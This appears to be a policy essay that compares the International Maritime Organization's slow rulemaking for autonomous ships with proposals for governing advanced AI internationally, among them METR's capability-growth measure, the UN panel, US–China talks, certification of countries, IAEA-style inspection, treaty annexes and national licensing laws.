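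Trade creates less demand for common rules in AI than in shipping. A ship built to one country's standard is nearly useless if the next port rejects it, and the owner can't rebuild it between voyages. An AI company can offer different versions in different countries or stay out of a country altogether. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model that handles images as well as text from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and lost some customers but kept the rest. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* nevertheless expects common standards to reduce friction between national rules, and developers complain about having to satisfy several regulators. This friction would matter more if large markets began to refuse models approved only elsewhere, as carmakers feared would happen with driverless cars.

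The IMO also had SOLAS, whose annex it can amend by tacit acceptance. Treaties of this kind cover AI inside ships, aircraft and cars, but not general-purpose models used for writing, programming or research. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, lets its parties leave out national security, and has no comparable technical annex. Governments wanting binding technical rules for general-purpose models would have to extend an existing treaty or write a new one, and a new one can be slow to take effect. The ballast water convention entered into force more than thirteen years after it was adopted.

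The slow deployment of autonomous ships gave the IMO the most room for error. Yara and Kongsberg announced their container ship in 2017, and in 2024 it still had three people on board. A shipyard builds one hull at a time, while an AI developer can give a new model to all its customers on the day of release. Companies sometimes release models in stages, starting with a few testers, but they decide how long each stage lasts.

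### How much changes during a four-year review

METR's best-known measure gives a sense of the difference in pace. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's "time horizon" as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours.

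The scoping exercise took 47 months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is time for about 13 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 8,192. The table gives the same calculation for other intervals at the IMO.

| Interval | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long gap between two MSC sessions | 11 | 3 | 8 times |
| Ship security code, start to adoption | 13 | 3.6 | 12 times |
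| Ship security code, start to entry into force | 32 | 8.9 | about 470 times |
| Scoping exercise | 47 | 13 | about 8,000 times |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. If 27 hours grew 8,000-fold, models would complete tasks that take a person about 110 years of full-time work. Nobody could time a person on such a task, so the measure would have become meaningless long before then. The figures do show that by the time a review on the IMO's timetable ended, the models it described would have been obsolete for years.

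The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Changing a 3.6-month doubling time by 10% in either direction gives a factor between about 3,700 and 23,000. The time horizons were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3, but that matters less here because the calculation uses only the rate. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the rate, and the data to test this are not public.

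Real work may also be changing more slowly than the benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Cotra, however, worries that the doubling time will shrink if AI keeps speeding up AI research. The IMO's timetable looks long even at a far slower rate of progress. If task length doubled every twelve months, it would still grow about 15-fold during a 47-month review.

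A better objection is that rules need not follow capability at all. The MASS Code's goal of avoiding collisions stays the same however good the software becomes, and a body writing rules for AI should copy this approach. But it shifts the burden to whoever tests the system, and the tests do have to keep up with capability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models are improving fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, and designing a good test is not one of those tasks, so for now evaluators get less help from AI than developers do.

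The goals for AI may also need to expand. A general-purpose model that gains a new ability, such as finding flaws in other people's software, can create a risk that the drafters of the goals may never have considered. The Code's benchmark is the safety of a conventional ship, which regulators know well, but many new AI abilities have no conventional equivalent.

Emergencies have sped the IMO up. It adopted the ship security code in thirteen months, which would be tolerable even at the rate of AI progress METR measured. But the drafters had a treaty to amend and measures that airports already used, and the attacks that prompted the code had left governments able to respond. Governments can learn from a disaster only if they can still act afterward, and *Signals in the Noise* doubts that they could if people lost control of an AI system.

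### Harms that the ship model never had to handle

A shipowner earns nothing from a ship until it sails, and then other people can see it, but a developer can use a model inside the company for months before releasing it, or never release it. METR's study of Anthropic examined this kind of use, with models helping to develop their successors. Rules like the MASS Code's, which begin with a certificate for going into service, would apply too late unless "service" included the developer's own research. A government could build a model in secret even more easily, because nothing like a port call would force it to show the model to anyone.

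Regulators can correct a mistake after approving a ship, but not after a developer releases a model's weights. A MASS certificate lapses when the ship changes flag, and a port can detain the ship. The IMO can also amend a poor rule after approving it, because the ships approved under it still have to return to port. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and train away its safeguards. A thief who steals the weights can do the same. No authority can recall those copies, so any check has to happen before release.

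Ship accidents are also local. The *Torrey Canyon* polluted the coasts of Britain and France, and the IMO had time to respond before the next disaster. Sister ships can share a fault but seldom all fail on the same day, whereas copies of a program can. In July 2024 a simple mistake in an update to CrowdStrike's security software, which has one narrow job, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. One AI model may serve millions of people and companies at once, exposing all of them to the same weaknesses. Autonomous shipping could develop this problem if most ships came to use the same navigation program. Under the Code, flag States approve ships one at a time, so they could find each ship safe without asking how many others depend on the same software.

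The IMO also never had to regulate something that the great powers were competing to build. It could leave warships out of the Code because a destroyer and a container ship are different objects, but a bank and an intelligence agency can use the same general-purpose AI model. Exempting military use from AI rules would leave out much of what worries governments about one another, and covering it would face the resistance that stalled the talks on weapons.

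Rivals can still agree that a danger exists. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, points out that more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the risks of advanced AI at the 2023 British summit. But that acknowledgement required little of them. Inspection would be harder to accept, because an inspector who learns enough to judge a model's safety may also learn how to build it. Anthropic gave a similar commercial reason for its redactions, saying they protected information that could help other developers catch up. A government could make the same argument about a foreign inspector, and there would be no counterpart to a port authority that could overrule it.

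## Existing bodies or new ones: the proposals for advanced AI

Governments that want international rules for advanced AI can adapt existing agencies, create a new one, or do both. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new bodies and describes five positions in the wider debate, three of which have already been tried in shipping.

| Position | What happened in shipping |
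|---|---|
| Regulate at home and let the effects spread | American plans for a port security law helped push the IMO into its security code |
| Apply existing international law as it stands | The Legal Committee found its liability treaties largely usable |
| Adapt existing agencies and treaties | The MSC wrote a new code and plans to make it binding through SOLAS |
| Create a new body modelled on an older one | Not tried |
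| Create a new kind of body | Not tried |

Maas and Villalobos focused on new bodies but warned that proposals for them often underestimate how strongly states now prefer to extend existing rules and agencies. They also found most of the proposals vague.

### Adapting the agencies that exist

An existing agency can start work at once. When the IMO took up autonomous ships, it had a nearly universal membership, flag States with surveyors, and a treaty it could amend without waiting for ratifications. A new body has to build all this first. States agreed on the IMO's founding treaty in 1948, but the organisation first met nearly eleven years later.

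Sector agencies also know the consequences of failure in their field. The IMO's drafters knew when stopping a ship is dangerous, whereas a general AI regulator would have to learn many such facts about each industry.

Some proposals would give existing bodies a larger role. Maas and Villalobos list a G20 committee to coordinate AI rules, and a safety unit inside the International Electrotechnical Commission, which would copy an early-warning system for food safety. (The commission writes some of the software standards that the MASS Code refers to.)

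The main objection is that no agency is responsible for general-purpose models. If a company built a ship's navigation program on one, the flag State would examine the ship and the program, but the Code gives it no authority over the model's developer. Aviation and vehicle regulators might encounter the same model in other products. None of them would test what it can do outside those products, such as breaking into computer networks, the kind of ability that worries governments most.

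Separate agencies also set separate standards. The IMO measures autonomous ships against a conventional ship, and the vehicle forum measures driverless cars against a competent human driver. The IMO avoided contradictions among its own treaties by writing one code, but no organisation can do that across agencies. The agencies could all refer to one shared standard for AI components, as the Code refers to outside standards for software, but none of the standards the Code lists is specific to machine learning.

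Many governments already regulate AI by sector at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that a quarter of the instruments it examined cover a single sector. In places without a general AI law, the existing rules are sectoral and cover subjects such as financial supervision, courts and procurement.

The study also shows why anything broader is hard to agree on. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI, and fifteen of those use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea set a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. The IMO could use a vague definition of an autonomous ship because it could leave flag States to decide which ships needed a certificate. An international licensing rule for models would need a more precise definition, because developers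 would otherwise pick the country with the narrowest one.

### What governments have built so far

Governments have put most of their international effort on AI into new forums. None of these can make binding technical rules for general-purpose models.

| Forum | Began | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Joint testing of models by national institutes |
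| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | General duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| G7 reporting framework | February 2025 | Companies publish how they follow a voluntary code |
| UN scientific panel | First met in March 2026 | Assesses the evidence on AI |
| UN Global Dialogue | July 2026 | Discussion open to all member states |
| US–China dialogue | September 2026 | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents |

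**The United Nations.** The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the panel first met on 3 March 2026. It released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, about ten months after the General Assembly created it. After agreeing to consider autonomous ships, the IMO took eleven months just to hold its first discussion of them. The panel could move faster because it assesses evidence and does not write rules.

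According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's central worry is that governments may get the solid evidence they need to regulate AI well only after the chance to act has passed. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the panel will lose its authority if it fails to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

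The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) said in September that governments and companies still disagreed about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. New co-chairs are preparing a second dialogue.

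In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), the World Internet Conference credits the United States with promoting the network of AI safety institutes that launched in San Francisco. Political support has since shifted. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) notes that the British and American institutes were soon renamed and that many attendees compared the 2025 AI summit to a trade show.

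The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty on the list. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) counted 16 signatory countries, none of them from the developing world as of July 2025, although five Latin American states had helped negotiate the text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names the EU, Britain and the United States among the signatories. It adds that a company that publishes a report under the G7 framework also creates a record that a court can later read.

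**The United States and China.** The two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September they agreed in Washington to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next round due in November (Caixin, 2026, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

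Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wanted the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models. By mid-November neither government had announced who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. The United States had tightened limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

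The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea suggests how the channel could work. It set rules for warships operating close together and required the two sides to meet every year to review it. Several scholars have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous weapons. The 1972 agreement worked without inspectors and without requiring either navy to give up ships, so it is a more realistic model for two rivals than the IMO's rules.

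China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose design is not yet settled. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) compares it with fourteen other AI governance instruments and bodies. Having many initiatives has not led to wide participation. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the leading AI initiatives, and that a hundred other states belonged to none. When states met that year for a UN summit on the future, Chesterman found no appetite or funding for an ambitious new body.

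### What a new body could do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors, starts with eight functions that need to be performed and groups them into four possible organisations.

| Possible organisation | Functions | Nearest thing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build agreement on opportunities and risks | The UN panel, which Bengio, one of the co-authors, now co-chairs |
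| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, monitor compliance, perhaps control chips and other inputs | Voluntary standards; national export controls |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop advanced AI and spread access to it | None |
| AI Safety Project | Research on making AI safe | Some joint testing by national institutes |

The IMO performs three of these functions. It sets standards, helps poorer states apply them and audits governments. It has never built ships, distributed them or controlled the supply of steel. It does little research, because classification societies and shipbuilding states supply the technical knowledge. An "IMO for AI" would therefore do only part of the second organisation's work and would depend on others for expertise.

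Ho and colleagues foresaw problems with each organisation. A safety project would need access to companies' best models, and could leave those companies with fewer safety staff if their researchers moved to it. The governance organisation might set standards too slowly, since models that were at the frontier a year earlier are already outdated and widely available. Ho and colleagues suggested that a small group of states might have to deal with urgent risks first. The IMO's record supports the worry about speed, but also suggests that a body can write rules quickly under pressure if it already has a treaty to put them in.

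### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, give the fullest plan for a governance organisation, and they borrow from the IMO, the aviation body ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models. It would work like this:

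1. States agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, and each writes them into a national licensing law.
2. The organisation checks the law and whether the country enforces it, and then certifies the country.
3. Certified countries refuse products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. They can also refuse to export AI chips and models to those countries.

In a stronger version, a country must put the trade restrictions into its own law to get its certificate. Treaties are usually hard to enforce because punishing a violator burdens the state that does it, and each state would rather leave it to others. If the restrictions were already law everywhere, states would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues admit that this version is harder to start, and that a few large markets could make it collapse by leaving.

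Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than, for example, 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A company training such models would need a licence of its own, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed company, and would have to report customers who were training frontier models.

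National regulators would inspect AI companies, so a country with leading developers would not have to admit foreign officials who might learn the companies' secrets. A country without the staff to do this could ask the organisation to inspect its companies. The MASS Code has no such service, and developing countries' worries about overseeing autonomous ships suggest that many would want one.

Shipping supports the plan less directly than the paper suggests. The paper notes that states with poor compliance risk having their ships turned away or held up in foreign ports. But a port normally detains a ship because of the ship's own condition or documents, not because its flag State did badly in an IMO audit. Aviation is a closer match. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' oversight meets ICAO's standards, and can bar the airlines of countries that fall short.

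The IMO's best precedent is the checking of seafarer training. The MSC lists the countries whose training meets STCW, and the EU does its own checks. In 2021 the European Commission threatened to stop recognising certificates from the Philippines, which supplies a large share of the world's seafarers. The Philippines reformed its system, and in 2023 the Commission decided to keep recognising its certificates. The pressure came from a market the Philippines needed, and Trager and colleagues expect their own scheme to work the same way.

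STCW also bars port inspectors from treating ships from non-party states more favourably than ships from party states. An AI agreement would need the same rule, or states would gain an advantage by staying out.

Enforcement is weakest at the border. Anyone can see a ship in port, but nobody can tell from a machine part whether an engineer designed it with an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues compare the problem to timber, where certified and uncertified planks look alike, so certifiers track the wood from owner to owner. They accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A rule limited to AI services sold directly to customers would cover less, but a government could enforce it.

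The plan would also work better on small countries than on large ones. A country that depends on foreign markets would suffer badly if it lost its certificate. The United States and China have most of the leading developers and enormous domestic markets, and either could start a rival scheme. The paper acknowledges that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on nuclear power or aviation. It suggests reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the nuclear agency does for nuclear technology, and says the organisation probably does not have to belong to the UN. It also called for states to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Britain held a summit in November 2023, but three years later the organisation does not exist.

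### Inspectors on the nuclear model

The best-known alternative is an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In spring 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. The proposed agency could inspect AI systems, demand audits and restrict deployment. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear plants themselves, whereas the IMO audits governments and leaves them to inspect the ships.

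The IAEA began quickly but gained its powers slowly. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and took the leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States strengthened its inspections in 1997. Maas and Villalobos cite this history as a reason to doubt that such an agency could keep up with AI. They also report that a critic named Stewart suggested copying the IAEA's advisory missions, which assess whether a country's regulator is ready for a nuclear programme. Such missions would resemble the IMO's audits and be much easier to negotiate than inspections.

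Chesterman thinks major changes in international institutions need a crisis, and that the IAEA exists because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The IMO's security code fits this view. Chesterman had earlier proposed an AI agency with a narrow purpose, mainly to stop weapons without meaningful human control and AI that people could not control or contain. The 2026 essay still treats the lack of such limits as the main gap, but puts more weight on the few companies that decide what to build and when to release it. AI differs in this way from nuclear weapons, which governments built, and from ships, whose builders cannot deliver a vessel that no flag State will register.

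An inspectorate also needs a way to check compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several plans, including one by Belfield that combines an AI agency like the IAEA with a chip agreement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All of them rely on tools that are not ready, such as chips that meter their own use and mathematical proof that a training run stayed within a limit. By contrast, surveyors had been inspecting ships' hulls for more than a century before the IMO existed.

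The most restrictive proposals would forbid some AI altogether. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a draft treaty whose parties would agree not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. The paper finds the case for such a treaty in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* incomplete. It says the book argues mainly that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, and much less fully that a treaty is the best way to prevent one and that states must adopt it now.

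A ban has one practical advantage over licensing, because regulators do not have to agree on how safe a system must be. But they do have to agree on which research leads to superintelligence, and the draft would also forbid activities that "materially advance" toward it. The IMO's experience does not help here, since it has never tried to stop anyone from inventing a type of ship. The ban on blinding lasers came early enough to succeed, but several governments and companies already regard advanced AI as essential.

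### One central body or several

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other treaties to ask whether one organisation should handle AI. They found arguments on both sides:

- **For one body:** it has more power over states and rival organisations, and it is cheaper to attend.
- **Against one body:** it is slow to set up, and if it fails or an industry captures it, everything fails together. States may also refuse to join a body with strict rules, or weaken the rules so that everyone can join.
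- **Either way:** governments can shop for the forum that suits them when there are several. This can delay rules, or it can rescue them from a forum that is stuck. Several bodies may also contradict one another or may learn to coordinate.

Trade talks show how adding parties slows agreement. In 1947, nineteen countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Dividing responsibility among separate bodies also causes problems. For example, the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of gases that turned out to worsen climate change.

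Shipping is a centralised field, and the IMO shows both effects. Three of its committees could form a joint working group on the ship's master, which would have been harder for three separate organisations. But autonomous ships also had to compete with the MSC's other subjects for time. The dispute over the climate framework, however, did not stop the MASS Code, because a different committee was handling the framework under a different treaty. Giving subjects separate committees and treaties within one organisation avoids much of the risk that Cihon and colleagues describe.

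Low attendance is a strong argument for having fewer bodies. Most of the IMO's members missed the meeting that finished the scoping exercise, and a small ministry cannot send engineers to a new AI agency as well as to Geneva and New York.

Cihon and colleagues recommended watching the existing bodies to see whether their rules conflict, whether they coordinate, and whether anyone fills the gaps. That was reasonable advice in 2020. Six years later there is little conflict, mainly because there are few binding rules, and no one has filled the gap for general-purpose models. The Carnegie Endowment expects several overlapping institutions to remain. The forums of 2026 fit that expectation, but at present none of them can make a binding decision.

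### A framework with technical annexes

States could instead sign a short treaty now, called a framework convention, and add the details later in protocols. The UN climate convention is the usual example, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals to copy it for AI. One, by Cass-Beggs and others, lists nine possible protocols. Maas and Villalobos recommend naming the protocols in the treaty, with a timetable for negotiating each, so that the framework does not remain without detailed rules.

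Protocols are slow because each is a new treaty that states have to accept. The climate convention's Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. SOLAS is better designed for technical matters, because states can amend its annex by tacit acceptance. An AI treaty on this pattern would put tests and definitions in its annex and lasting duties in its articles, such as licensing large developers, reporting incidents and keeping a register of data centres.

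Arms control treaties are mixed models for keeping rules up to date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft with commentary, notes that states have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an easier procedure for technical changes. In 2019 its parties used this procedure to add the Novichok nerve agents to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals, a year after these agents had poisoned several people in England. The change took effect in June 2020. The paper proposes a review conference every three years but acknowledges that this may be too slow.

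A treaty is probably too slow for advanced AI, and so is amending its annex by tacit acceptance if the annex contains numbers. A SOLAS amendment takes at least 18 months, and at the rate METR measured, the length of task that AI can complete would grow 32-fold in that time. The annex should therefore state who must test what, and leave the figures to guidance that a standing group of experts can change within weeks.

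The rule for objections would also need rethinking. At the IMO, parties with half the world's tonnage can block an amendment, and no single country's register is that large. The natural equivalent for AI would be computing power, but the United States probably has more than half of the world's, so a rule copied from SOLAS might give it a veto. If the rule counted only states, a majority with no AI industry could try to bind the two countries that have one, and those two would leave. Requiring objections from at least two large AI states to block an amendment might be an acceptable compromise.

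Governments would still need to accept the treaty itself, which can take many years, as it did for the ballast water treaty. States can shorten the wait by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally, as they did with the 1947 trade agreement for almost half a century, until the World Trade Organization replaced it.

### A small club first

A small group of states can agree faster, and on stricter rules, than a large one. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with such a group and expanding it, partly because the prospect of being left out may persuade others to join. Ho and colleagues warn that states that had no part in writing the rules may be hard to recruit later. The G7's voluntary code for AI companies is the clearest existing example of rules written by such a group.

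The autonomous ships project also began with a small group, but its sponsors worked inside the IMO, where other states such as China could join the work. A small group that drafts rules outside a universal body does not give other states that opportunity. Willing states wrote the landmine treaty among themselves, and the largest military powers still have not joined it.

The most useful club for governing advanced AI would be the United States and China, because one agreement between them could cover most of the leading developers. The dialogue they began in September is the closest thing to a start. Gilad Abiri suggests in Caixin that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A short list of shared requirements, such as a risk assessment, outside testing and a plan for when something goes wrong, would resemble the approval steps in the MASS Code and could later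 become an annex to a wider treaty.

Former American officials told Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, that the talks also give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that too, which gives them a reason to disclose as little as possible. The two sides could start with incidents that are already public, where neither has much left to hide.

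### National laws first

Some people would start with national law. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a law for leading AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

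According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. It is fair to suspect this of any company that proposes its own rules. But mandatory evaluators and a power to stop training would also bind Anthropic, and they would end its control over what METR may see and publish.

The ship rules support starting with national regulators. The IMO relies on flag States to approve ships, and Norway was supervising autonomous ships years before the Code existed. Trager and colleagues likewise assume that the leading AI states will have regulators before an international body can certify them. National law can also create demand for a common standard, as the American port security law did in 2002. An American AI law could have a similar effect if it covered foreign models sold in the United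 States.

A national law cannot reach a developer that does not need the country's market, however, so an American waiting period would not slow a Chinese company working for Chinese customers. If American companies lost their lead because of the wait, Congress would face pressure to repeal it. The law would therefore last longer if China adopted a matching rule.

The waiting period also shows why day-to-day decisions have to stay with national regulators. The IMO requires long documents 13 weeks, or 91 days, before a meeting, so Amodei's longest waiting period would end before delegates met.
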